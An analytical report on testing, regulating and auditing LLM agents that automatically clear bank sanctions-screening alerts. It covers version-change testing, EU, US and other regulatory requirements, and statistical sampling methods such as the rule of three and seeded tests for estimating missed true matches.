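The bank can start by giving the agent's whole configuration one version number, including the model, the prompt, the policy, the reasoning setting, both thresholds and the screening software that supplies the alerts. If any of these changes, the bank has a new version, and its old test results may no longer apply. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that such changes can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the firm's own code, and may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

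Someone who is not responsible for the backlog should approve any change that lets the agent close more alerts. Staff should be able to make cautious changes, such as lowering the clearing threshold or switching the agent off, without permission, so that they can act as soon as they suspect a fault.

Before release, the bank should run the new version on a fixed set of old cases and on a fresh set, as *RADE* (2026) recommends. The fixed set allows a direct comparison with the previous version, while the fresh one may reveal problems with new kinds of names. *RADE* also proposes measuring drift as the share of cases where the two versions produce different outcomes. A difference may be an improvement, so somebody has to inspect the cases that changed.

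The bank should calculate this measure separately for known true matches. In the example above, the two versions differ on 0.004% of all alerts but on 4% of the true matches. Kaplan recommends comparing a model with itself first, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In earlier research that Kaplan cites, two GPT models contradicted themselves in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. At the 2.8% rate, an unchanged agent would change 2,800 of the invented bank's 100,000 decisions, and four extra misses would be impossible to see in the total. Kaplan also says that when a test finds no change, testers should report how large a change they could have missed, which depends on the number of true matches in the test.

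If the bank changes the model and the prompt together, it won't know which change caused a new error. *AI Assurance* (2026) considers this the riskiest kind of update and advises testing each change alone before testing them together. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically blocking any update that fails set standards until someone has reviewed it. For screening, one sensible standard would be that the new version must not clear any true match that the old one escalated.

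A gate can't stop a change that the provider makes without telling the bank, so the bank also has to repeat the tests on a schedule. Between full tests, it could run Chauvin and colleagues' method. They estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large platform supplied the probabilities the method needs.

The bank can't delay list updates while it tests the agent, because its legal duties may begin as soon as a person is listed. It can load the new entries immediately and send every alert on them to a human reviewer until it has tested the agent on similar names.

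The bank must also reopen old clearances when a list entry, a sanctions programme or a customer's details change, as OFAC advises for false hit lists. ARIA dates each stored rule or case and marks it as outdated or superseded when an expert supplies new information. This helps with future alerts, but the bank still has to find the earlier alerts that the old rule cleared.

Recording which version closed each alert makes this search cheaper. Suppose the invented bank discovers that an update a month ago introduced a fault. With those records, it has to review about 7,900 clearances, for just under $40,000. Otherwise, it may have to review all 95,000 from the year, for $475,000, while any listed customers cleared by mistake can still use their accounts.

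## What do regulators require when software clears an alert?

Sanctions law bars banks from dealing with listed people and holds them responsible if they get an alert wrong, but it usually lets them decide how to sort their alerts. The main exception is a European provision that applies from 10 July 2027 and requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain automated decisions about customers. The provision doesn't mention alerts, so banks have to work out whether clearing one counts as such a decision.

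Banks must follow laws and regulations. Supervisors' guidance is usually not binding, but a bank that ignored it may struggle to defend itself after a breach. Opinions from law firms and software sellers have no legal force, and some make the European provision sound broader than it is.

### US sanctions law and OFAC's advice

Under strict liability, a bank is responsible for a breach whether an analyst or an agent cleared the alert. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026), an article from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes criminals using AI to produce false documents and identities. These can lead to wrongly cleared alerts, because the birth date that rules out a match often comes from the customer's own documents. If the listed Dmitri Valkenov opened an account with a forged passport giving his birth year as 1991,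 an agent could follow the bank's policy, clear the alert and still leave the bank in breach.

OFAC's general advice is in its 2019 framework for compliance programmes, which recommends management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. OFAC considers the quality of a firm's programme when it decides on a penalty. The framework lists faulty screening software among the common causes of violations, such as software that misses list updates or alternative spellings, but it gives no guidance on who may clear an alert.

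The closest thing to a US requirement for human review is FAQ 48, a 2015 answer that only makes recommendations. In it, OFAC called human intervention "critical" and said that "some hands-on research may be necessary". The answer also advises firms to analyse an alert before they call OFAC, and generally to talk to OFAC before blocking a transaction unless the match is exact or they have other information that confirms it.

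FAQ 48 concerns screening software in general and doesn't mention AI. A bank could argue that an agent does the hands-on research when it opens the customer's file and searches a company register, but it would be harder to argue that this counts as human intervention.

FAQ 48 and OFAC's guidance on false hit lists suggest that OFAC expected a person to make the first decision and would allow software to repeat it. Neither text extends to an agent that closes a new alert by itself.

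US sanctions regulations require banks to keep records of transactions that fall under them, and in March 2025 OFAC extended the period from five years to ten. A wrongly cleared payment is one of those transactions. Because the bank doesn't know at the time which clearances are wrong, it has good reason to keep the records of all of them.

### New York's rule on testing and certification

Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's rules took effect in 2017 and applies to banks, foreign bank branches and money transmitters that the state licenses. Each must maintain a filtering programme, manual or automated, that is reasonably designed to stop transactions OFAC prohibits.

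The institution must test the programme end to end before and after introducing it. The tests cover the input data, the matching logic, the thresholds and the results, and, where relevant, the validity of any models. It must then keep checking that the lists and thresholds suit its risks. Every April, its board or a senior officer certifies that the programme complies, and the institution keeps the supporting records for five years.

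Part 504 doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers decisions on alerts. The institution needs qualified staff or outside consultants who are responsible for reviewing and deciding alerts. A manager can be responsible for a process without deciding every case, so this doesn't clearly forbid letting an agent close alerts on its own, but somebody has to answer for the agent's decisions. A senior officer who signs the certificate would want to know the agent's miss rate.

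### US model-risk guidance excludes AI agents

In April 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks should test and oversee their models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside its scope.

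The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering compliance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance.

The new guidance treats the four kinds of clearing software differently. A false hit list and a fixed date rule probably don't count as models, because the definition leaves out deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them. A statistical score is a model, so the guidance covers it. The guidance excludes language-model agents. If a bank combined a date rule, a score and an agent, it would have official advice on how to test the score but not the other two.

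Even that advice is not enforceable. The OCC says supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A commentary in American Banker complains that the agencies have left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. In April, the agencies promised to ask for public comment soon on banks' use of AI, including agents.

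The exclusion doesn't let banks use agents without testing them, because sanctions law and Part 504 still apply. The guidance covers model testing, independent validation, monitoring after launch and checks on vendor products, and a bank could sensibly apply all of these to an agent anyway.

### What Article 76(5) covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets common anti-money-laundering rules for banks, crypto firms, estate agents and many other businesses. It applies directly, without national legislation. Article 76(5) allows these firms to make decisions by automated means, including with AI, on three conditions:

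1. The system uses only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, the checks a firm makes on who its customers are and what they do.
2. Certain decisions are "subject to meaningful human intervention".
3. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

The second condition applies to decisions:

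- "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship" with a customer;
- "to carry out or refuse to carry out an occasional transaction" for a customer;
- "to increase or decrease the extent of the customer due diligence measures" under Article 20.

An occasional transaction is one outside a continuing relationship, such as a single money transfer by a walk-in customer. The human intervention is meant "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The article doesn't define "meaningful", but a person who approves every decision without looking at the evidence could hardly ensure accuracy.

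### Is clearing an alert one of these decisions?

On a narrow reading, clearing an alert is only a finding that the customer and the person on the list are different people. The bank decides separately about its relationship with the customer, and only that decision requires human involvement.

The article's structure supports this reading. It first permits automated decisions in general, then lists those that need human intervention. That list would be pointless if every automated decision needed it. The legislators also wrote a broader rule when they wanted one. Under Article 75, firms can share AI-generated information through formal partnerships only if the process had "adequate human oversight", whatever the information is about.

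The wider reading can also have absurd results. A bank checks all its customers against the lists every night, and most trigger no alert. If clearing an alert counts as a decision to keep the customer, so does the absence of an alert, and a person would have to confirm millions of non-matches.

Article 20 supports the wide reading because it makes sanctions checks part of customer due diligence. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), a submission from a trade body for payment firms, cites Article 20(1)(d) in connection with name screening. If an alert is all that is holding up a new customer's account, clearing it may effectively decide whether the account opens. A person who then approves the account relying on a note that says "no match" can't ensure that the decision is accurate.

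The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about credit scores in 2023. In a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under general data-protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling did not concern Article 76(5), but it suggests that a bank can't always avoid a rule about decisions by calling the software's output a finding.

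The two readings have different consequences in different situations:

| Situation | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent clears a new customer's only alert, and the account opens | A person must take part in opening the account | A person must also examine the alert |
| Agent clears an alert on a walk-in customer's single transfer | A person must take part in the decision to send it | A person must also examine the alert |
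| Agent clears an existing customer's alert after a list update | No person needed | A person must examine the alert, if leaving the account open is a decision to maintain the relationship |
| Agent clears an alert on an existing customer's payment | No person needed | Probably no person needed, because the payment is not an occasional transaction |
| Agent decides that a customer is no longer a PEP, and the bank drops its extra checks | A person must take part in dropping the checks | A person must also examine the agent's finding |

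Under either reading, a bank cannot open an account without human involvement. The narrow reading is more convincing for existing customers, because clearing an alert involves no new decision about them. The wide reading is more convincing for new customers and walk-in transfers, where clearing the alert may determine whether the bank opens the account or makes the transfer.

For payments, a bank can also argue for the narrow reading because its duty not to make funds available to listed people comes from separate sanctions regulations. Checking an existing customer's payment against a list may therefore not involve a decision under the anti-money-laundering regulation.

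A cautious bank could have a person examine the alerts in the first two rows and let the agent clear the others. Suppose 8,000 of the invented bank's 95,000 clearances involve new customers. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 270 hours a year, compared with almost 3,200 for all 95,000. The bank would satisfy the wide reading in the cases where that reading is strongest, and would still save most of the review time.

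Commentators often leave out these distinctions. RegTech Analyst's *EU’s AMLA sets stage for AML compliance overhaul* reports the view of Napier AI, a compliance software company, that sanctions screening must retain human oversight. Article 76(5) doesn't mention sanctions screening, so this view is at best an interpretation of it. Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* makes the broader claim, in a heading, that "Automated processing requires human oversight", but also notes that large institutions can no longer realistically review every customer or transaction by hand.

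### The conditions on data and explanations

The other two conditions in Article 76(5) apply to any automated decision under the article, including those that don't need human intervention. So if clearing an alert counts as a decision, they apply to it even on the narrow reading.

The limit on data may cause problems for language models. An agent that compares a passport with a list entry uses information the bank collected for due diligence, and a news search done as part of the same checks probably qualifies too. But if the agent cleared an alert using general knowledge from its training, such as that a politician had died, it would be relying on data the bank never obtained. A bank can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to cite a document in the file for every fact it uses, and having ordinary software confirm that the document exists.

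The European Union regulation also forbids biased and discriminatory decisions based on sensitive data, which under EU law includes ethnic origin and religion. A name is not usually sensitive data in itself, but a model may associate it with a religion or ethnic group. If an agent unnecessarily escalated far more customers with Arabic names than others, those customers would face more delays, and the bank should find out why the agent was escalating them.

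The right to an explanation matters mainly to people whose alerts were not cleared. Mr Volkenov would have no reason to challenge a decision that he is not the listed man, but might well challenge a refusal to open his account. The bank would then need an explanation that matches how the decision was made. However, a model's written reason can contradict its decision, as Qwen's errors in Huyut's test showed.

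Article 77 requires firms to keep unredacted copies of the documents and information they gather for due diligence. EU anti-money-laundering rules normally require firms to keep these records for five years. A firm may store references instead of copies if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. An agent's reference to a live web page would not meet that standard, because the page might change.

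### European guidance on automatic closing

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has proposed guidance that addresses the automatic closing of alerts. AMLA (2026) held a consultation from 3 June to 3 September on draft guidelines for monitoring customers and expects to publish the final version in the last quarter of the year.

AMLA's draft guidelines mainly concern transaction monitoring rather than list matches. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms should automatically close the outputs of monitoring only where automated analysis finds no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk. AMLA therefore accepts that software may close some alerts without a person deciding on them.

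This condition depends on accurate analysis. An agent that misreads a birth date will find no risk and close the alert, and the closure will appear to follow the guidance. Under the draft, firms should test their monitoring regularly and validate material changes to it, which partly addresses this problem. As CMS explains, having advanced technology doesn't prove that the monitoring works. Firms must also be able to explain to supervisors what their tools do and how they reach their results.

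The draft's one link to sanctions is a proposed requirement that a firm's monitoring be able to spot patterns that may indicate sanctions evasion. The Electronic Money Association wants AMLA to delete this requirement because it considers name screening the main control and says the regulation doesn't require more. If the requirement stays, the draft's condition on closing alerts automatically would apply to some sanctions alerts, but still not to ordinary name matches.

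Respondents disagree about how hard AMLA is pushing firms to automate. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch civil-liberties group, says the draft obliges firms to use automated tools for some customer reviews unless this is impossible. It wants the passage deleted because, it says, automated risk profiling is currently prohibited. That overstates the law. General EU data-protection rules restrict some automated decisions but don't ban all profiling, and Article 76(5) will expressly permit automated decisions subject to conditions.

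The Electronic Money Association supports AI but wants AMLA to say clearly that firms only have to consider using it. It argues that rules or manual checks may still work for smaller firms, and that supervisors should judge how well the monitoring works, whatever technology a firm uses. CMS also describes a duty to assess whether advanced tools would help, not to buy them. A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* adds that the draft calls for effective human oversight of these tools "where appropriate".

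Another disagreement is about how much a firm must know about a tool it buys. The draft requires the firm to have enough information to oversee and question a model, but not a full technical understanding of it. The Electronic Money Association asks AMLA to confirm that this information doesn't include source code, model parameters or training data. That seems reasonable for an agent built on another company's language model, because a bank can learn more about the agent's miss rate by testing it than by reading the model's parameters. But the bank needs to know when the model changes.

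Biometric Update published a stricter opinion that a model is not a compliance tool if it cannot explain why it dismissed an alert. But a fluent explanation is a poor substitute for accuracy. On Huyut's corrected data, the policy rule gave no reasons but missed fewer listed people than the models that explained their decisions.

### Sanctions guidance and instant payments in the EU

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has issued two sets of guidelines on sanctions controls, and both have applied since 30 December 2025. One covers governance and risk assessment at financial institutions. The other tells payment and crypto firms which data to screen, how to calibrate the screening system and how to analyse alerts. National supervisors must follow the guidelines or explain why they don't. The guidelines are more relevant to list matches than AMLA's draft, but they address screening as a whole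 rather than AI agents.

The EU has also removed much of the pressure to clear alerts within ten seconds. Under Regulation 2024/886, firms that offer instant euro transfers must check their own customers against EU asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after a new listing takes effect. They must not check the payer or recipient against those lists again during the transfer.

For these transfers, the bank has no live alert to clear. A person can review alerts from the daily check, and the bank can restrict the account in the meantime. The ban on live checks covers only EU asset freezes, so a bank that also screens against the US list may still get alerts during a payment. Even so, the regulation weakens the strongest practical argument for auto-close.

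### Other countries and international standards

In the UK, OFSI has been able to impose civil penalties on a strict-liability basis since June 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' controls, requires adequate systems against financial crime but has no general rule that a person must clear each sanctions alert. It has said it doesn't plan special rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, including those that make senior managers personally accountable. In a 2023 review of more than 90 firms, the FCA ran test names through their screening systems and found poorly calibrated tools and backlogs of alerts. A bank could also use test names to check an agent's clearances.

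The United Arab Emirates has some of the most detailed guidance on testing. CBUAE expects banks to test a screening system before launch, using old transactions where appropriate, and to test it again after fixing any serious faults. Banks should also check the quality of the data that feeds the system at least every 12 to 18 months. These checks could reveal placeholder birth dates in a new customer database, though a bank that checks only every 18 months could miss them for that long.

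CBUAE accepts both manual and automated screening but requires the bank to show that its method works. It expects a quality-assurance process to check that reviews are accurate and sufficiently detailed. Staff may need to review a case manually when automated controls can't detect everything relevant, such as when a payment is illegal only because of the combination of who is involved and what they are doing. The bank should promptly tell senior management and the board about system failures or poor calibration that affect the results.

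In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Under the proposal, which covers generative AI and agents, institutions should test and monitor their AI and provide human oversight in proportion to the risk. The proposal applies to AI generally, so an institution would have to judge for itself how much oversight a cleared sanctions alert needs.

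The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has encouraged automation more actively. In September 2024, it asked banks to study whether AI could improve their monitoring of suspicious activity. The request concerned transaction monitoring, so it is not an endorsement of agents that close sanctions alerts by themselves.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards that countries put into their own laws. Its Recommendations 6 and 7 require countries to apply certain UN sanctions "without delay", as Huyut notes. Banks therefore have reason to find true matches quickly, and an agent might help by sorting a backlog within minutes. But the requirement doesn't justify clearing false positives without review, because a bank can comply by freezing the right accounts promptly while other alerts wait.

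### The main rules compared

| Rule | Status | Human review of clearances | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's FAQ 48 and 2019 framework | Guidance on screening and compliance in general | FAQ 48 calls it "critical" | Framework recommends testing and audits | Separate binding rule: ten years |
| New York's Part 504 | Binding; covers automated screening | Not explicitly for each alert; qualified staff are responsible for decisions | Before and after launch, then continuing checks | Five years |
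| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable; excludes AI agents | No requirement for agents | Advice on testing for the models it covers | No binding requirement |
| EU Article 76(5) | Binding from 10 July 2027; covers AI | Required for listed decisions; unclear for alerts | Not specified in the article | Normally five years, under Article 77 |
| AMLA's draft guidelines | Draft; cover automatic closing in transaction monitoring | Not required if analysis finds no material risk | Regular tests and validation of changes | Documentation of the monitoring |
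| EBA's sanctions guidelines | Guidance; supervisors comply or explain | Firms need procedures for analysing alerts | Firms should test their screening | Firms should document their controls |
| UAE central bank's guidance | Guidance on a binding duty to screen | Quality checks on reviews; manual review in some complex cases | Before launch; data at least every 12–18 months | Data sources and testing schedule |

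## How many cleared alerts must be checked to find the errors?

If the invented bank checks a random 5% of the alerts its agent cleared, it has about a one-in-ten chance of including at least one of the year's two wrong clearances. Larger random samples improve the odds slowly. The bank can learn more by checking all of the riskiest clearances and by adding known true matches to the queue to see whether the agent escalates them.

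### Why the sample should come from cleared alerts

An investigator can still clear a false positive that the agent escalates, but nobody sees a true match that the agent clears. Huyut therefore recommends drawing the review sample from cleared alerts rather than escalated ones.

Many firms don't check their clearances. In early 2022, Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, asked 65 firms about their sanctions controls. According to its *Feedback from sanctions thematic questionnaire and screening systems examinations*, 25 did not monitor the matches they had dismissed, and 22 did no quality assurance on their screening results. In the UK, the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that poor alert handling had led firms to dismiss true matches.

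### What a random sample can find

A 5% sample of the 95,000 clearances is 4,750 alerts. Each wrong clearance has a 95% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance that both are outside it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The table shows how the odds change with the size of the sample, at $5 a review:

| Clearances checked | Cost | Chance of including at least one of the two errors |
|---|---|---|
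| 3,000 | $15,000 | 6% |
| 4,750 (5%) | $23,750 | 10% |
| 27,800 (29%) | $139,000 | 50% |
| 73,800 (78%) | $369,000 | 95% |
| 95,000 (all) | $475,000 | 100% |

Including an error in the sample is also only half the job, because the reviewer still has to recognise it.

Random samples are little better at detecting drift. If a change in the agent raised the number of wrong clearances from two to six, a 5% sample would have a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The bank would probably find no errors in its samples either before or after the change.

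Most firms have even fewer true matches to find. Among the UK firms that told the FCA they used automated or repeat screening, 95% had not identified a true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had not identified one in their payments. A firm like that could sample its cleared alerts for years without finding an error, even if its agent could not recognise a true match.

A reviewer can learn more from a random sample by also checking whether the agent's reason for each clearance was valid. Invalid reasons are far more common than wrong clearances, because an agent can misread a record and still be right that the customer isn't the listed person. Huyut's models misjudged the birth date in about one alert in 60. At that rate, 4,750 clearances would contain about 80 such mistakes, enough for the bank to learn what kind of error its agent makes, but not how often that error lets a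 listed person through.

### The rule of three

Suppose a bank checks 3,000 random clearances and finds no errors. Some of the clearances it didn't check could still be wrong, but it can work out how high the error rate could plausibly be.

If one clearance in 1,000 were wrong, each one checked would have a 99.9% chance of being correct. The chance of 3,000 correct ones in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. An error rate of 0.1% or more would therefore produce at least one error in 3,000 checks about 95% of the time or more. If the checks find no errors, 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

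The same reasoning works for any sample. Let p be the wrong-clearance rate and n the number of clearances checked. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For 3,000 clean clearances, the bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%.

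If 0.1% of the 95,000 clearances were wrong, the agent would have missed 95 true matches. It escalated 98, so it would have missed 95 out of 193, or 49%. The clean sample of 3,000 therefore can't rule out an agent that misses almost half of all true matches.

The rule also shows why checking a fixed percentage of cleared alerts is a poor standard. The largest number of misses consistent with a clean sample is about 3 divided by the fraction checked. For a 5% sample, that is 60, whether the bank clears 10,000 alerts a year or a million. Sixty misses would be a small problem for a bank with thousands of true matches, but at the invented bank they would mean a miss rate of 38%.

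### What supervisors recommend

Supervisors ask for quality checks, but their published guidance doesn't appear to set a sampling rate for cleared alerts. CBUAE suggests that reports to senior managers include the proportion of matches cleared as false positives, but that proportion barely changes when more true matches are wrongly cleared. Singapore's regulator emphasised checks by two people and risk-focused quality assurance, according to a summary by the software vendor Ripjar, *Singapore AML Update* (2022).

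The most specific numbers come from OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for the US agency's own bank examiners. It gives a general form of the calculation above, where C is the confidence level and p is the error rate the examiner wants to rule out:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The lowest error rate in the handbook's table is 1%. To rule it out, an examiner must find no errors in a sample of 230 items at 90% confidence, 299 at 95% or 459 at 99%. The formula assumes a large population, so the sample size is the same for 10,000 items as for a million.

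These samples suit loan files, where a 1% error rate may be tolerable, but they are far too small for cleared alerts, where a 1% rate would mean 950 misses at the invented bank. The program that clears every alert unread has a wrong-clearance rate of only 0.1%, so it would pass the 299-item test about 74% of the time. Under the formula, ruling out a rate of 1 in 47,500 requires checking about 142,000 clearances and finding no errors, and the bank makes fewer clearances than that in a year.

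The OCC tells examiners who need a lower rate to consult its economists, and says that only testing the whole population can rule out errors completely. It also limits each result to the period the sample covers, so a bank that updates its agent in July can't treat clean samples from the spring as evidence about the new version.

### How lawyers sample discarded documents

Lawyers face a similar problem in US litigation, where each side must hand over the documents relevant to a case. They often use software to decide which documents nobody needs to read, and they check the results with an elusion test. *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, an article from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, defines this test as a random sample of the documents not due for production or human review. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant corresponds to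 a bank's wrong-clearance rate.

An elusion test is more informative in litigation because relevant documents are much more common than true matches. In a hypothetical case in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones. A sample of 2,000 clearances from the invented bank would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one of the two errors.

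The author of that article, Douglas Forrest, argues that the test can mislead even when relevant documents are common, because it assumes that human reviewers made no mistakes with the documents they did read. His example has five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Relevant, estimated from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
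| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

With the elusion test alone, the lawyers would count all 250,000 documents in the first row as relevant and add the estimated 80,000 relevant documents in the last row. They would conclude that they had found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Samples from all three groups show that they had found only 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and he chose the numbers in this example. But he cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test indicated that a review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert who examined a random sample of the whole collection estimated that the review had found 64%. Judges in cases about Uber and about insulin prices rejected defendants' plans to rely on elusion tests alone.

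A bank's sample should therefore include alerts that people cleared as well as those the agent cleared. Suppose investigators at the invented bank wrongly cleared 10 of the 98 true matches that the agent escalated. The bank's overall miss rate would be 12%, but a sample of only the agent's clearances would include none of these 10 errors. They would be easier to find than the agent's errors, because they would be among only about 4,900 alerts. A 5% sample of those alerts would have a 40% chance of including at least one.

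The person who checks the sample should also judge each alert without seeing the earlier decision. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) states that estimates of how many relevant documents a review found are valid only if they rest on independent assessments.

### Checking the riskiest clearances in full

A bank can review some kinds of clearance more heavily than others. Suppose the invented bank's agent cleared 90,000 alerts because the birth dates conflicted and 5,000 on the name alone, and both errors are among the 5,000. Checking all 5,000 would cost $25,000, only $1,250 more than the 5% random sample, and would be certain to include both errors.

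Ordinary software can do a basic check of the other 90,000 without human reviewers. It can compare the dates again and list every clearance where the agent found a conflict that the policy doesn't recognise. It can also list clearances that contradict the agent's own assessments, which Huyut notes costs nothing. On the corrected data, Huyut's three models made 62 wrong clearances in total. These two checks should catch the 30 that rested on a misread date and the 17 that contradicted the model's assessments, leaving 15 in which the model had classed the name as different. Huyut recommends that humans review a sample of clearances made for that reason.

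The method depends on knowing where the errors are likely to be. A bank that used DeepSeek and checked only the clearances based on names would have reviewed 3 of its 21 errors. Comparing the dates again also won't reveal an error if the birth date in the customer's file is wrong.

The bank should therefore also check a small random sample of the other cleared alerts, in case it has misjudged which ones are risky. It can't use results from the risky group to estimate the error rate elsewhere. The OCC makes the same point about judgmental samples, which examiners choose by experience instead of at random.

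Importance sampling combines the two. The bank checks risky alerts more often, then corrects for this when it estimates the total number of errors. If it checks all 5,000 name clearances and a random 1% of the other 90,000, an error in the first group counts as one and an error in the second counts as 100, because each alert checked there represents 100. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) describes importance sampling as one of the most effective methods for evaluating record matching when true matches are rare. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) also adjust the sampling as results come in, so that reviewers check more of the alerts that will most improve the estimate.

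Importance sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time, but they still learn little about a group they barely examine. If they check 900 of the 90,000 alerts and find no misses, the rule of three still allows for up to about 300 in that group.

### Testing with known true matches

The bank can measure the miss rate with a seeded test. It creates fake customer records based on listed people, puts them into the queue, and counts how many the agent clears. Every seeded record is a true match, so the bank doesn't have to review thousands of false positives to find one.

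The OCC's formula gives the number of seeds, with p now standing for the miss rate the bank wants to rule out at 95% confidence:

| Miss rate to rule out | Seeds needed if the agent misses none | Seeds needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The invented bank's agent, which misses 2% of true matches, would have only about a 1-in-400 chance of catching all 299 seeds. But a random sample of 4,750 of its clearances would contain no missed matches nine times out of ten. Seeded tests are also better at detecting drift. With 149 seeds, the bank should expect about three misses at a 2% miss rate and about nine if the rate rises to 6%.

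The bank has to decide before testing how many misses it will accept. If it keeps adding seeds until the result looks good, the figures in the table no longer apply. A strict test will also reject some good agents. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail the 299-seed test almost four times in five, because a single miss is enough to fail. Using 473 seeds and allowing one miss makes such an agent more likely to pass without weakening the conclusion.

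Ideally, the seeds enter through the same systems as real customers. A bank that gives them straight to the agent won't notice faults in its customer database, such as placeholder birth dates. The bank has to keep the list of seeds where the agent can't read it, and staff need to remove escalated seeds before anyone reports an invented customer to the authorities.

### Seeds that are too easy

A seeded test measures the miss rate only for the seeds, which may be much easier to match than real cases. The simplest way to make seeds is to copy names and birth dates from the sanctions list, but a listed person who wants an account is unlikely to give details that match the list exactly.

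In Huyut's results, DeepSeek missed 1 of 558 listed people (0.2%) whose birth dates agreed with the list, and 20 of 559 (3.6%) whose dates had a small discrepancy. A bank that tested DeepSeek with 299 seeds whose dates agreed would have a 58% chance of seeing no misses, and might conclude that the miss rate was below 1%. If the 299 seeds had small date discrepancies instead, the bank would almost certainly see several misses.

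The bank therefore needs enough seeds of each important kind. To rule out a 2% miss rate for each of the six forms of name in Huyut's test, it would need 149 seeds of each form, or 894 in total. The seeds should also represent many different people. An agent that recognises one listed man will probably recognise him again when his name is spelled slightly differently, so 149 versions of his name are much weaker evidence than the names of 149 different people.

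Past true matches could provide realistic seeds, but the bank only knows about the ones it caught, and these may leave out the kind it misses. Published breaches can fill part of that gap. For example, the bank could invent customers whose passports differ from the list in the way the Bank of Scotland customer's did.

Seeds can also be wrong, like the 21 customers with faulty birth dates in Huyut's test. Two such customers in an earlier pilot had raised the policy rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut didn't investigate at the time. A bank can check its seeds by running a fixed rule on them before giving them to the agent. If the rule should catch every seed but misses one, that seed is probably faulty.

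Supervisors already use seeds to test whether screening software raises alerts. Jersey's regulator had the systems of 23 firms tested with the names of listed people and PEPs, some exact and some altered. Four firms could not show that they had tested their software adequately. Three had problems caused by outdated software, and the fourth wasn't using fuzzy matching. The exercise did not cover how firms assessed the alerts, so it would not have caught an agent that cleared them wrongly.

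### What to do after finding an error

One error in a random sample usually means there are more. If the invented bank found one wrong clearance among 4,750, its best estimate would be 20 for the whole year, since it checked one alert in 20. The upper bound would be about 95. The true number could still be two, if one happened to fall in the sample, but the bank would have no grounds for assuming that.

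The bank first has to restrict the customer's account, trace past payments and report any breach. The FCA found that in 2025 firms took an average of 116 days to report a potential breach after identifying it.

The bank should also stop the agent from closing similar alerts on the day an error is found, even if the full cause isn't yet known. For example, if a reviewer finds that the agent cleared a customer because it treated a swapped day and month as a conflict, every alert with a small date discrepancy should go to a person from then on. The agent will make the same mistake with other customers, so suspending only alerts about that customer would be too narrow.

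Next, the bank looks for earlier clearances with the same fault. The OCC tells its examiners to find the root cause of an error and ask whether several errors share an attribute. They can then draw a new sample from the affected group and consider whether the bank should review past cases. The FCA also treats root-cause analysis after a screening mismatch as good practice, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026).

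For the swapped birth date, software can list every clearance in which the two dates differ by a swap, one year or one digit. If there were 400, reviewing them all would cost $2,000, so the bank would have no reason to sample. Errors in names are harder to search for because software can find reordered names but can't reliably find every transliteration that the agent misjudged. The bank should therefore recheck all 5,000 of the clearances that were based on the name alone.

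If nobody can explain the error, the bank can't tell which alerts are similar, and the safe course is to suspend all automatic closing. That would give staff more than 1,800 extra alerts to review a week, or about 300 hours of work at ten minutes each. Suspending only the name clearances would add 16 hours. A bank needs to know in advance who would do this work. At Vanquis, a correct alert went unread for about a week while staff were busy with a similar recheck.

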